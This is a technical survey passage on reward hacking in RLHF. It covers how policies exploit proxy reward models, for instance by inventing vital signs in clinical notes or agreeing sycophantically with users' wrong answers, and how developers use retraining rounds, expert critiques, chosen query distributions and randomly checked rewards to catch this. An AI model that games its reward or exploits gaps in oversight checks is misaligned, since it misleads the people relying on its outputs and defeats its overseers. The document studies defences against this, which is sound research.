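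Repeated retraining may never settle on a stable proxy. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem under which it does, but the theorem requires, among other conditions, that a small change in the proxy cause only a small change in what the policy writes. Reinforcement learning generally violates this condition. In the straight-line example, a change of slope sends the policy from one extreme to the other.

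### The same labels in more rounds

Wolf and colleagues did not compare four rounds of labels with a single round of the same total size. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) made that kind of comparison at Google DeepMind, using a 9-billion-parameter policy. A larger reward model, trained on human preferences, supplied the labels in place of people. One method collected every comparison on the starting policy's responses. A second retrained the proxy on all the data after every 25,600 comparisons, then trained the policy again from the beginning. A third updated both the proxy and the policy after every 64 comparisons.

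For the same number of comparisons, the repeated methods did much better than the single round. Asghari and colleagues note that shorter periods help more, but that training new models each time would take too much compute, so they moved to small continuous adjustments. Their best version also chose pairs on which the proxy was uncertain. It needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the single round with 200,000, though this tenfold reduction comes partly from the choice of pairs.

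Earlier algorithms with continuous updating improved for a while and then collapsed, even though they kept receiving new labels. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive amount to every reward signal.

### Written feedback from an expert

A comparison shows only which output is better. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) got more information from each trusted check by having an expert write a detailed critique and then give a score out of 100. They trained one policy to write short stories and another to plan the best first experiment for a proposed alignment research project. In both cases, the expert was a stronger AI model rather than a person, and the proxy started as a copy of the model being trained.

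| | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and proxy | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Expert | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Gain from training on the expert's own scores | 39 points | 18 points |
| Share recovered with an unmodified proxy | 8% | 39% |
| Share recovered by revising the proxy's prompt | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Share recovered by fine-tuning the proxy | up to 100% | 100% |

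Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 expert judgements. Ye and Benton call the resulting gain the performance gap and report every other method as a share of it. In one baseline, the unmodified proxy graded with the expert's instructions but had seen none of the expert's feedback. This baseline still used trusted checks, because the expert evaluated the policy every 50 to 100 steps to find where to stop training. Another baseline used feedback to improve the policy's instructions without changing its weights. It recovered none of the performance gap on stories and 25% of it on research plans.

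### Why revising the prompt stopped helping

In the prompting method, the expert model read 10 graded outputs and wrote a rubric, a set of grading instructions for the proxy. Ye and Benton generated 10 or 20 rubrics at a time and kept the three whose scores agreed best with the expert's on 800 to 960 other outputs. They then trained the policy for 50 steps and had the expert grade 100 new outputs. If the expert's score had fallen significantly, they generated new rubrics. Otherwise, they continued training with the same ones.

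On stories, retraining the proxy recovered up to 35% of the gap with about 3,000 expert judgements, about 50 times fewer than the full run on expert scores used. On research plans, it recovered about 35% with 30 times fewer expert judgements than the full run, which is no better than the 39% recovered by the unmodified proxy. These multiples overstate the method's advantage, because the run on expert scores must have passed 35% well before it ended.

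Most of the expert judgements went into choosing between rubrics and watching for overoptimization, and only ten at a time went into writing a rubric. Using fewer judgements to monitor the policy would save much more than using fewer to train the proxy, but the minimum needed to detect exploitation is a statistical question.

Nearly all the improvement came in the first round. After that, the proxy gave almost every story close to the top score, even with a new rubric, so GRPO had little to learn from. New rubrics also failed to restore the proxy's original agreement with the expert. Ye and Benton interpret this to mean that a prompt becomes less and less able to correct the proxy's judgement once the policy has optimized against it. A new prompt changes the proxy's instructions but not its network, which may be why the proxy's blind spots remained.

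Putting examples of expert grading in the prompt mostly worked worse than using rubrics, because the policy overoptimized sooner. The exception was giving each story topic its own examples, which recovered about 35% with roughly 5,000 judgements, though the same method did nothing for research plans.

Choosing the graded outputs more carefully did not help either. Ye and Benton tried picking outputs on which the proxy's repeated grades varied most, or on which proxy and expert disagreed most, and neither method improved agreement with the expert over random selection. Agreement varied more between two prompts written from the same outputs than between selection methods. This result applies only to prompts, which can take in five or ten critiques, so it doesn't contradict the benefit Asghari and colleagues found when choosing thousands of training comparisons.

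Other researchers have kept revised criteria useful for longer. In *CARE*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) gave each prompt its own list of criteria and revised it at every training step. A judge model compares the policy's highest-scoring response with a reference answer that GPT-4.1 wrote before training. If the response satisfies a criterion only superficially, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a rule that sets the reward of any offending response to zero. Otherwise, it writes a sharper criterion based on the main difference in quality between the two. Of the methods they tested, only this one kept improving against the GPT-4.1 answers throughout 300 steps.

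*DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write research reports, likewise revises its criteria because fixed ones can't adapt to new behaviour. It adds negative rules as exploits appear, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). *DR Tulu* and *CARE* both look for exploits during training instead of waiting for the expert's score to fall, which may explain why *CARE* did not stall the way Ye and Benton's rubrics did. *CARE* also needs no new trusted judgements during training, but its judge has to recognize an exploit from a single good answer.

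### Fine-tuning on the critiques

Fine-tuning changes the proxy's weights instead of its instructions. Ye and Benton trained the proxy to reproduce the expert's critique and score, first on the starting policy's outputs and then, at fixed intervals, on outputs from the latest policy. After each proxy update, policy training continued without restarting. The table includes the number of new critiques per 100 training outputs, calculated from batch sizes of 64 outputs per step for Qwen3-8B and 128 for Haiku 4.5.

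| Policy | Initial critiques | New critiques per round | Steps per round | New critiques per 100 outputs | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 20 | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 14 | about 80% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | 5 | about 80% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 9 | 100% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 5 | 100% |

Haiku 4.5 recovered the whole gap with 10 times fewer expert judgements than training on the expert's own scores used. Qwen3-8B recovered it with 3 times fewer, and about 80% of it with up to 20 times fewer. After the initial batch, a check rate of about 5% was enough for full performance on one task and most of it on the other. The two lighter Qwen3-8B settings did equally well, although one used three times as many critiques. Ye and Benton attribute the shortfall in those two settings mainly to unstable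 training in later rounds, which they did not try to fix by tuning.

The initial batch had to be large. A little fine-tuning made Qwen3-8B agree with the expert less than it had before training, and it became clearly better only with more critiques and several passes over them.

The written part of the feedback was essential. Ye and Benton trained another proxy to predict only the expert's score, using as many judgements as in the heaviest Qwen3-8B setting. Each update made the proxy agree with the expert again, but the policy always overoptimized within 200 steps. In another test, they removed the scores and kept the critiques. The proxy read the expert's critique, wrote its own assessment, and was then trained to produce that assessment without seeing the critique. This recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as the full critique and score did with the same amount of data.

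A likely reason is that a number, like a bare preference, doesn't show why a story is weak, so the proxy can learn to score something like length instead. A critique that quotes a clichéd line and explains the problem makes this mistake less likely. But the proxy trained on critiques, unlike the other, also reasoned in writing before it gave a score, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of better feedback from that of reasoning first. Raychev and colleagues found that proxies that gave a bare verdict usually trained better policies, which suggests that reasoning alone is not enough.

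Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. Their expert was also easier to learn from than a panel of people might be, although its repeated scores for the same story varied by 4 to 5 points. And as with any gold model, if the expert's taste was mistaken, matching it would still count as success.

### Many small rounds or one large one

Like Wolf and colleagues, Ye and Benton found that overoptimization was difficult to reverse. This favours short rounds, which let developers correct the proxy before the policy goes far wrong. A single large round also uses every label on outputs that the trained policy may no longer produce.

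Short rounds also have drawbacks. Each needs enough labels to improve the proxy, and small batches can fail to do that, as happened in the early fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retraining the proxy after every 100,000 training samples gave better results than after every 25,000 or 50,000. The researchers suspect this was because they reset PPO's critic each time, and it gave poor guidance until it had learned again. A large first batch followed by smaller ones, as in Ye and Benton's fine-tuning runs, is a sensible way to divide the labels, but they did not test other divisions of the same total.

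Reversing the damage matters much less if developers can restart the policy. Restarting takes more computing power but no more trusted checks. Ye and Benton took the proxies from successive rounds and trained a new Qwen3-8B policy from the beginning against each. The second- and third-round proxies recovered the full gap, but the first-round proxy, trained only on the starting policy's outputs, did not. All of them agreed with the expert about equally well on outputs close to the starting policy's, and the later ones were better only after several hundred steps of training. The later proxies had also been trained on more critiques, so the newer outputs may not explain the whole difference. Developers can therefore still use an overoptimized policy as a source of exploits to label, even if they then discard it.

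Meta recovered from one such failure. The reward model scored the twelfth version of its chat model higher than the previous one in 70.7% of comparisons on users' prompts, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but in only 43.7% on internal prompts. When Meta tested that version on users, engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues then capped a new version's win rate under the reward model at 65%, and later versions improved engagement again. Their training process begins from the original Llama 3.1 model, so the next version did not inherit what the twelfth had learned. Where restarting is too expensive, each round has to end before the true reward falls far, and developers need enough trusted checks during the round to detect the decline.

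## Which outputs to check, and how many cheap labels to buy instead

A proxy can agree with the trusted check on almost every output and still be dangerous to optimize. In the toy case, only 1% of the starting policy's outputs are exploits, so the proxy's average error over all the outputs is 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. After strong optimization, though, almost everything the policy writes is an exploit.

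Before training, the starting policy's outputs are the easiest ones to check, but ten checks on them have only a 10% chance of including an exploit. Retraining the proxy in rounds avoids this problem by waiting until exploits are common, but each round requires a new batch of checks and another training run. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, asked which outputs developers should check to repair the proxy once and then train against it safely. Their answer is a distribution over outputs, called the query distribution Q. Developers draw n outputs from Q, get trusted scores for them, revise the proxy, and train the starting policy against the revised version.

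### Coverage times remaining error

The best possible policy maximizes the true reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. The regret is how far the trained policy falls short of it on that measure. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ C × V / 2β.

V is the error that remains after the revision, measured as the variance of (true reward − revised proxy) over outputs drawn from Q. C, the coverage factor, is the largest ratio of the probability that a policy gives an output to the probability that Q gives it. The policies considered are those that training could produce from the revised proxy, the true reward, or any weighted average of the two.

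The proof moves from the revised proxy to the true reward using the mixture (1 − t) × proxy + t × truth, as t goes from 0 to 1. The regret equals 1/β times the integral of (1 − t) × (variance of the error among outputs of the policy trained on that mixture). Each of these policies gives every output at most C times its probability under Q, so each variance is at most C × V. The integral of 1 − t is ½, which gives the bound.

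The table applies it to the toy case with β = 0.02, before any revision of the proxy.

| Outputs checked | C | V | Bound on regret | Chance that ten checks include an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy's (1% exploits) | 100 | 0.006 | 16 | 10% |
| An even mix of honest answers and exploits | 2 | 0.16 | 8 | 99.9% |

The actual regret is about 0.7, so the bound is far too loose to predict it. The bound is more useful for choosing Q. With the starting policy's outputs, V is small because the error is rare, but the large C indicates a problem. With the even mix, the error is easy to see, and V and the bound both fall to zero once the revision corrects it. Nobody choosing Q knows how far V will fall, because that depends on how well the revision goes, so Dandapanthula and colleagues minimize C alone.

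### The envelope

C depends on the true reward, which is also unknown, so Dandapanthula and colleagues consider every reward within a certain distance of the current proxy. For each output, they find the highest probability that any policy trained on one of those rewards would give it. These maxima form the envelope, and dividing them by their sum, Z, turns them into a distribution.

No other Q has a smaller worst-case C. The ratio of an output's maximum to its probability under Q, averaged over outputs drawn from Q, is Z for any Q that leaves out no possible output. The largest ratio can't be smaller than that average, and if Q is proportional to the maxima, every ratio equals Z. This theorem comes from Shtarkov's 1987 work on coding messages. In the toy case, the policy almost always exploits under one plausible reward and is almost always honest under another. Both maxima are close to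 1, so the envelope is an even mix of exploiting and honest outputs.

The distance from the proxy has two limits, one on the standard deviation of the proxy's error and one on its range, S. Suppose a policy trained on the unrevised proxy gives an output probability s. When the limit on the range is the tighter one, the output's maximum is

s / (s + (1 − s)e^(−S/β)).

If S is three times β, the maximum for an output with probability 0.5 is 0.95, about twice as high, while the maximum for an output with probability 0.001 is 0.02, about 20 times as high. So the envelope is the proxy-optimized policy's distribution with extra weight on its rarer outputs.

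To sample from the envelope, developers first train a throwaway policy against the unrevised proxy. They can then draw outputs from that policy and keep each one with a probability proportional to its extra weight. This needs no further training but can be extremely slow. In simulations, the expected number of draws per accepted output ranged from about 1 to more than 10⁴⁵. Developers can instead train the policy further with a bonus of β times the logarithm of the extra weight. One optimizer recovered the envelope this way in all 1,458 test runs. A version closer to ordinary training, which estimates its updates from samples, succeeded in 1,026. These tests used short lists of possible outputs, and the bonus method has yet to be demonstrated at scale for language models.

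### How many checks it takes to find every exploit

Dandapanthula and colleagues count the necessary checks in a simple model. There is one good output and K bad ones, which the proxy overrates equally. The starting policy produces a bad output with total probability ε. Checking an output corrects the proxy's score only for that output, so developers have to find all K bad ones. Under strong optimization, one missed bad output can end up with most of the policy's probability.

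This is the coupon collector's problem. If each draw is equally likely to be any of K items, seeing them all takes K(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K) draws on average, which is roughly K log K. If only a fraction ε of draws produce one of the items, the average number of draws is 1/ε times as large.

| Outputs drawn from | Order of growth | For K = 100 and ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope | K log K | about 500 to 1,000 |
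| Starting policy | (K/ε) log K | about 52,000 |

They also prove that no query distribution can beat the order K log K.

Real revisions usually generalize better than this. A single rule against invented measurements corrects the scores of thousands of notes, so K is best read as the number of separate kinds of exploit. The factor of 1/ε remains even when there is only one kind. With ε = 1%, finding an exploit of that kind takes 100 draws from the starting policy on average, and two to four from the envelope.

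### Eight clinical notes

In the first of the paper's two experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations. The proxy was an 8-billion-parameter model that awarded up to two points for each of nine elements, including medications, vital signs and the treatment plan. GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for a physician, rating the quality of each note and counting the invented facts.

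The proxy was weakest on vital signs. In one transcript, the doctor says only that they look normal. The note lists a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and three more readings, although nobody had mentioned any numbers. The proxy gave the note 18 points out of 18.

For each query distribution, eight notes received trusted scores. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the disagreements and rewrote the proxy's instructions, and the researchers then trained the policy with DPO. They did this three times for each distribution. The table shows the results after 128 updates, measured on 192 new notes for each trained row and 64 for the untrained model.

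| Source of the eight checked notes | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Starting policy | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The direction of the effect is clear, but its size is uncertain. The 95% interval for the difference in invention runs from 4.7 to 40.6 percentage points, and 26 of the 38 bad notes in the second row came from a single run. Quality in the last row is about the same as before training, so the repaired proxy prevented damage without producing a detectable improvement.

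In the first run, the instructions for both revised proxies warned against inventing vital signs. The instructions based on ordinary notes gave at most one point to a section with a false claim, and zero if the invention was pervasive. But they also gave zero to a note without vital signs when the doctor had supplied none, so inventing a few could still raise the score. The instructions based on envelope notes gave zero for any made-up set of numbers.

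Most of the benefit came from checking the outputs the proxy leads to, and little or none from the envelope's extra weighting. Dandapanthula and colleagues also drew eight notes directly from the throwaway policy, without reweighting them. After 64 updates, 1 of 192 notes had three or more invented vital signs, compared with 4 for the envelope and 29 for the starting policy. The two methods were already similar, because the researchers had set the sampler to accept about 80% of the throwaway policy's notes. Across the three runs, 17 of the 24 checked notes were the same.

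An earlier version with older models gave similar results, though it had only one run per method. Invention rose from 0.8% of notes to 22.1% with the unrevised proxy and to 17.4% after eight checks on ordinary notes. It fell to 0.2% after eight checks on envelope notes.

### Draws and checks in the sycophancy test

The second experiment measured the number of draws exactly. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 58 trivia questions, each after a user had suggested a wrong answer. It could give only the correct answer or the user's, and it gave the user's 3.1% of the time. Optimizing against the proxy, which rewarded agreement with the user, raised the error rate to 37.7% at a KL weight of 0.25. Because each question had only two possible outputs, the researchers could calculate each optimized policy without training.

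| Answers drawn from | Error rate after 256 draws | Draws needed to cover all 116 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 33.5% | more than 14,000 |
| Proxy-optimized policy | 4.8% | 1,055 |
| Envelope | 2.1% | 450 |

The ratio between the first and last rows is close to 1/ε, as the theory predicts. But most of those 14,000 draws repeated answers that already had a label, so a developer who stored the labels would need 116 checks under any of the three methods. The advantage is smaller, though still large, when measured by the number of different answers checked. After 58 different answers, the error rate was 36.9% for the starting policy and 19.4% for the envelope. Long responses almost never repeat, so almost every draw would need a new check.

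The envelope's weighting matters more when the proxy overrates several exploits by different amounts. In a simulation with four bad outputs, the proxy overrated the worst by so much that the optimized policy produced it about 400 times as often as the next. Checking that policy's outputs repaired one exploit and left the regret almost unchanged, while 64 checks from the envelope removed nearly all of it. Retraining in rounds would also have worked here, because each round exposes the next exploit, but it would have taken more training runs.

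### How close the truth has to be

The envelope is optimal only if the true reward lies within the assumed distance of the proxy, and Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers typically can't verify this. Their experiments don't test what happens when the assumption fails. In the clinical experiment, both scores ran from 0 to 1, so the proxy's error could never have a range above 2 or a standard deviation above 1. The assumed limits were at least that large, so they ruled out no possible true reward. The same was true of the limits in the sycophancy test, and in the simulations the researchers set the limits using the true reward.

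A simple example shows the risk of setting them too tight. Suppose half of the starting policy's answers are plain ones worth 0.8, which the proxy scores at 0.3. The other half are worth 0.6, and the proxy scores them correctly. With β = 0.05, the proxy-optimized policy gives a plain answer about once in 400 outputs. If developers allow for errors with a range of 0.5, which is the actual range, half of the envelope's checks go to plain answers. If they allow for a range of 0.1, fewer than 2% do, and the developers will probably never learn that the policy has almost stopped giving its best answers.

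Setting the limits too wide wastes checks, because the envelope gives extra weight to every rare output, including harmless ones. In simulations with four bad outputs, removing 90% of the regret took up to 16 checks when there was one good output, 32 when there were five, and 64 when there were 13. A language model has an enormous number of rare outputs, which may be why the clinical sampler was usable only when it stayed very close to the proxy-optimized policy.

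If a developer has no idea how wrong the proxy is, it seems sensible to split the checks between the starting policy's outputs and those of a policy trained against the proxy. Checking the starting policy can reveal good outputs that the proxy underrates, and checking the trained policy can reveal the proxy's most attractive exploit. This split did badly in the simulation with four unequal exploits, so finding the other exploits would still take several rounds.

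### Why choosing by uncertainty may not help

Ye and Benton found that choosing graded outputs by disagreement or by variation in the proxy's grades was no better than choosing at random. The clinical results suggest this may be because random samples from a policy trained against the proxy already contain its main exploits, and one example of an exploit is enough to add a rule to the prompt. A second possible reason is that Ye and Benton compared selection methods by average agreement with the expert. Repairing an error that affects one output in a hundred hardly changes that average, even if it would have changed the course of training. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

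Other work has saved labels by choosing them carefully. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), a process reward model scores each solution with several separate output heads. Solutions the model is confident about are left out, and an expensive judge labels the rest. Shen, Sun and Ton, in *Active Reward Modeling*, choose which comparisons to label and report better results than other selection methods, particularly when they allow comparisons between responses to different prompts.

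Uncertainty is a good guide to what a proxy has not yet learned, but it often misses errors the proxy has learned. The proxy that gave 18 out of 18 to invented vital signs showed no uncertainty, and several heads trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues targeted confident errors. A small reward model scored 1,000 solutions to each maths problem, and 80% of those selected for labelling were the highest-scoring solutions with wrong final answers. A larger reward model, rather than people, supplied the labels. The researchers estimated that this selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions uniformly. The advantage seemed to shrink at the largest budget, perhaps because selecting 200 of only 1,000 candidates left little choice. The method also needs an easy way to tell that a final answer is wrong,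 which is available for maths problems but not for clinical notes.

### Ten cheap labels or one trusted one

Developers can also spend part of the budget on cheaper labels, for instance from less experienced annotators or a small model. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this choice in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, using yes-or-no versions of standard language tasks. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B first on cheap labels from a model about a sixteenth of its size, then on trusted labels. They set notional prices of $1 for a trusted label and $0.10 for a cheap one.

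They found three regimes. With a budget of $64 or less, it was best to buy only cheap labels. From $256 to just under $1,024, a mixture was best, and above that it was best to buy only trusted labels. The table gives the best accuracy that this two-stage training reached at several budgets, averaged over three tasks on which guessing would score 50%. (Adding two examples with cheap labels to each prompt raised accuracy by up to 5 points.)

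| Budget | Accuracy | Best share of cheap labels |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

At $257, a 90% share of cheap labels means roughly 1,200 cheap labels and 135 trusted ones, so about half of the money still goes to trusted labels. At $1,025, the cheap labels use only about 4% of the money, which fits the boundary near $1,024.

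The regimes follow from diminishing returns. Early on, the model can learn what the task is even from unreliable labels, and it learns more from ten of them than from one trusted label. Once it has learned most of what it can from unreliable labels, one trusted label helps more than another ten unreliable ones. Using the trusted labels on the examples the partly trained model was least certain about raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at a budget of $257, which is within the error bars, and made no difference at higher budgets.

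The thresholds apply to 2024 models and would probably be lower now. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, 256 trusted examples were enough to elicit most of Llama-3 70B's knowledge, but 1,024 did not reliably do the same for the 8-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten trusted examples, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted, so Mallen and Belrose found no budget at which cheap labels helped it. Better cheap labels also narrowed the range of budgets where mixing them with trusted labels was worthwhile, because they worked well enough alone.

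These results come from classifiers that nothing was optimized against. A classifier that copies an error affecting 1% of the labels loses about one point of accuracy, but if a reward model copies the same error, a policy can learn to produce the mislabeled kind of output all the time. The budget split that gives the most accurate reward model may therefore not give the best policy, and developers should be more cautious about using cheap labels to train a reward model than the dollar thresholds suggest.

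### When cheap labels can replace trusted ones

Cheap labels reduce the need for trusted ones only if they share some structure with them. Zhu, De Souza and colleagues (2025), in *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, set out four conditions under which they provably do. The conditions compare two ideal policies, one learned from unlimited trusted preferences and one from unlimited proxy preferences:

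1. Two prompts get the same distribution of responses from the trusted policy exactly when they get the same distribution from the proxy policy.
2. Every distribution of responses that the trusted policy uses also occurs somewhere in the proxy policy, perhaps for the wrong prompts.
3. A small set of numbers is enough to describe all these distributions.
4. When the proxy policy responds to two prompts in similar ways, so does the trusted policy.

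Under these conditions, the trusted policy is the proxy policy plus a small correction. Developers can use plentiful proxy data to learn how prompts group together and what responses look like. They then need trusted data only to learn the correction, which maps each proxy response to the right one.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a student doctor and an experienced one. Two patients describe the same morning headache in different words. Both doctors see that the cases are alike, but the student blames stress and prescribes painkillers, while the experienced doctor orders a blood test because a headache after lying down can be serious. The student gives both patients the same wrong advice, so one correction fixes it for both. If the student's records sort 10,000 patients into 50 such groups, the experienced doctor may need to review only a few cases from each.

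A worked example by Zhu and colleagues meets the conditions exactly. The trusted policy chooses among three answers, and the proxy policy uses the same log-probabilities divided by 5. If the trusted policy gives the answers probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, the proxy gives them 49%, 31% and 20%. The proxy's probabilities are far too even, but they preserve every distinction. Raising them to the fifth power and rescaling them recovers the trusted policy, so the trusted data is needed only to estimate the exponent.

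Crowd workers without medical training would probably fail the first condition. If they give the same advice for a morning headache as for any other headache, the two kinds of patient look identical in the proxy data. The correction depends only on the proxy's response, so it can't treat them differently, no matter how many trusted labels are used to learn it. The clinical judge had a similar fault. It required numbers for vital signs whether the doctor had read them out or had only called them normal, and no adjustment to the finished list of numbers could distinguish the two visits. Fixing this required going back to the transcript, as the revised instructions did.

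The theorem gives a very large saving only when its conditions hold, and proxy data alone can't confirm that they do. Real annotators will rarely meet the first condition, which requires an exact match. But the conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, so cheap labels may help even when they fail. The conditions are most useful for choosing cheap annotators, who should notice the same distinctions as experts, even if they draw the wrong conclusions from them. Pooling the proxy and trusted data loses the saving, because the more numerous proxy labels outweigh the trusted ones and keep the result close to the proxy policy.

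### Spending scarce checks on a larger model

Developers also have to choose which model to train with the checks, and it need not be the one they plan to release. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Sang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to use the same set of maths problems with checkable answers. The first was to train a 1.7-billion-parameter student directly with GRPO. The second was to train an 8-billion-parameter teacher with GRPO and have the student learn from the teacher.

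The student first learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each token in responses the teacher had written. It then wrote its own responses, and the teacher gave each token a reward equal to a constant times log(teacher's probability / student's probability). If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the logarithm is +1.1, and the student becomes more likely to write that token. If the teacher gives it 0.05 and the student 0.5, the logarithm is −2.3, and the student becomes less likely to write it. A check on the final answer would supply only one number for the whole response.

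| Training of the student | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Directly on checked answers | 75.9% | 19.8% |
| Both stages, from a teacher without GRPO training | 71.5% | 15.0% |
| First stage only, from the trained teacher | 76.0% | 22.4% |
| Second stage only, from the trained teacher | 77.6% | 23.0% |
| Both stages, from the trained teacher | 79.3% | 25.2% |

The teacher is a proxy, and it was useful only after the trusted checks had improved it. Before that, learning from the larger model was worse than direct training. The same ranking appeared with Llama models on maths and with Qwen2.5 models on programming, where the trained teacher raised the student's score on the HumanEval benchmark from 87.9% to 91.2%. A larger teacher was not necessarily better. A 14-billion-parameter teacher brought the student to 78.6% on MATH, so Sang and colleagues recommend the smallest teacher that clearly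 outperforms the student and transfers well.

This kind of proxy is also harder to exploit than a reward model. The KL divergence from the teacher is lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly, so further optimization moves the student toward the teacher's behaviour rather than toward ever higher scores. The student can still inherit any exploit the teacher learned.

Checks on the student became more useful once it had learned from the teacher. In another test, Sang and colleagues used half of the problems for the teacher and for transfer to the student, which then scored 75.4% on MATH. Training the student directly on the other half raised its score to 78.5%, whereas repeating the first half gave only 75.7%. Using all the problems for the teacher did 0.8 points better still, but that difference is too small to settle how to divide them. Mallen and Belrose's mixed regime also uses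 cheap supervision first and trusted labels afterwards.

*Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tries to combine the teacher's token-level rewards with an answer check. Adding a GRPO objective to the teacher's rewards gave only marginal gains, because one number per response has little influence beside a reward for every token. The method instead uses the result of the answer check to adjust the teacher's token-level rewards.

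Sang and colleagues held the number of labelled problems fixed but not the computing power, and training the teacher takes much more. If an expert had to judge each response, GRPO on a larger teacher would use up trusted checks just as quickly as GRPO on the student, so training the teacher would save checks only if it learned more from each one.

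## Putting a small share of trusted checks into the reward

Developers can also put trusted checks into the reward. Each training output has a known chance ρ of being checked, and the reward combines the check's result with the proxy's score. Developers then don't have to retrain the proxy or know in advance what the exploits look like. But accuracy can depend heavily on the formula that combines the two. In one experiment that checked 5% of responses, accuracy stayed at 32% with one formula and rose to 98% with another.

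Let f be the proxy's score for an output, and Y the value that a trusted check returns or would return.

### Replacing the proxy's score

The simplest formula uses the trusted score Y for checked outputs and the learned reward f for the rest. In the toy case, an honest answer gets 0.8 either way. An exploit gets 0.2 if someone checks it and 1.0 otherwise, so its average reward is 1 − 0.8ρ, where ρ is the share of outputs checked. Honest answers get more on average only if ρ is above 25%.

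More generally, let g be the amount by which an unchecked exploit out-earns an honest answer, and ℓ the amount by which a checked exploit falls short of one. Exploiting pays if (1 − ρ)g is greater than ρℓ, so honesty is the best policy only if

ρ > g/(g + ℓ).

In the toy case g is 0.2 and ℓ is 0.6, so the threshold is 25%. Subtle exploits are harder to deter. If padding an answer gains 0.2 from the proxy and lowers the true reward by only 0.05, the threshold is 80%. A policy may have many exploits available, and ρ has to exceed the highest of their thresholds.

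With a KL penalty, checking a smaller share of outputs than the threshold still helps somewhat. For β = 0.02, the best policy in the toy case exploits the reward on more than 99% of outputs without checks, 97% with checks on 5% of outputs, and 7% with checks on 20%. With checks on 25%, both kinds of answer earn the same average reward, so the share of exploits stays at its starting value of 1%.

Developers can lower the threshold by penalizing the exploits they catch. If a checked exploit received −5 instead of 0.2, ℓ would be 5.8 and the threshold would be 3.3%. But developers would have to choose the size of the penalty and which bad outputs deserve it, and penalizing every failure would discourage honest attempts at hard tasks.

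### Dividing by the chance of a check

Inverse-probability weighting does not use the proxy. An unchecked output gets a reward of 0, and a checked one gets its trusted score Y divided by the check rate ρ. The average reward is therefore ρ × Y/ρ = Y, which is correct at any check rate above zero. At a 5% check rate, a checked honest answer gets 16 and a checked exploit gets 4.

If every output has the same chance of being checked, the division only rescales the reward, which changes its strength relative to a KL penalty. When the chances differ, the division is essential. Suppose developers check 20% of long answers and 5% of short ones. Without the division, a long answer receives on average four times as much reward as an equally good short one, so the policy learns to write longer answers.

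The disadvantage is noise. Choosing at random which outputs to check gives the reward a variance of (1/ρ − 1)Y². When 5% of outputs are checked, the standard deviation for an honest answer is about 3.5, while the true difference between an honest answer and an exploit is only 0.6. That difference reaches twice its standard error only after averaging over about 140 outputs of each kind. If every output were checked, one of each kind would reveal it.

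### Using the proxy as a first estimate

The doubly robust return starts from the proxy's score and corrects it when a check is available. An unchecked output earns f, and a checked one earns f + (Y − f)/ρ. The average is

(1 − ρ)f + ρ(f + (Y − f)/ρ) = f + (Y − f) = Y.

The proxy's score cancels, so the average is correct however bad the proxy is. The proxy affects only the noise. An unchecked output's reward is off by f − Y, and a checked output's reward is off by (1/ρ − 1)(Y − f). Squaring these errors and weighting them by their probabilities gives

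(1 − ρ)(Y − f)² + ρ(1/ρ − 1)²(Y − f)² = (1/ρ − 1)(Y − f)².

If the proxy's score for an output is exactly right, the lottery adds no noise. The table compares the three formulas in the toy case at a check rate of 5%.

| Reward | Honest, unchecked | Honest, checked | Exploit, unchecked | Exploit, checked | Average for honest | Average for exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
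| Inverse-probability weighting | 0 | 16 | 0 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Doubly robust | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −15 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The doubly robust return in effect penalizes checked exploits by exactly enough to offset the gains from unchecked ones. It penalizes only outputs that the proxy overrated, so an honest failure that the proxy scored as a failure gets no penalty.

It is less noisy than inverse-probability weighting only while fewer than about half of outputs are exploits, because beyond that the proxy is wrong about most of what the policy writes. When 1% of outputs are exploits, its average variance in the toy case is about a hundredth that of inverse-probability weighting.

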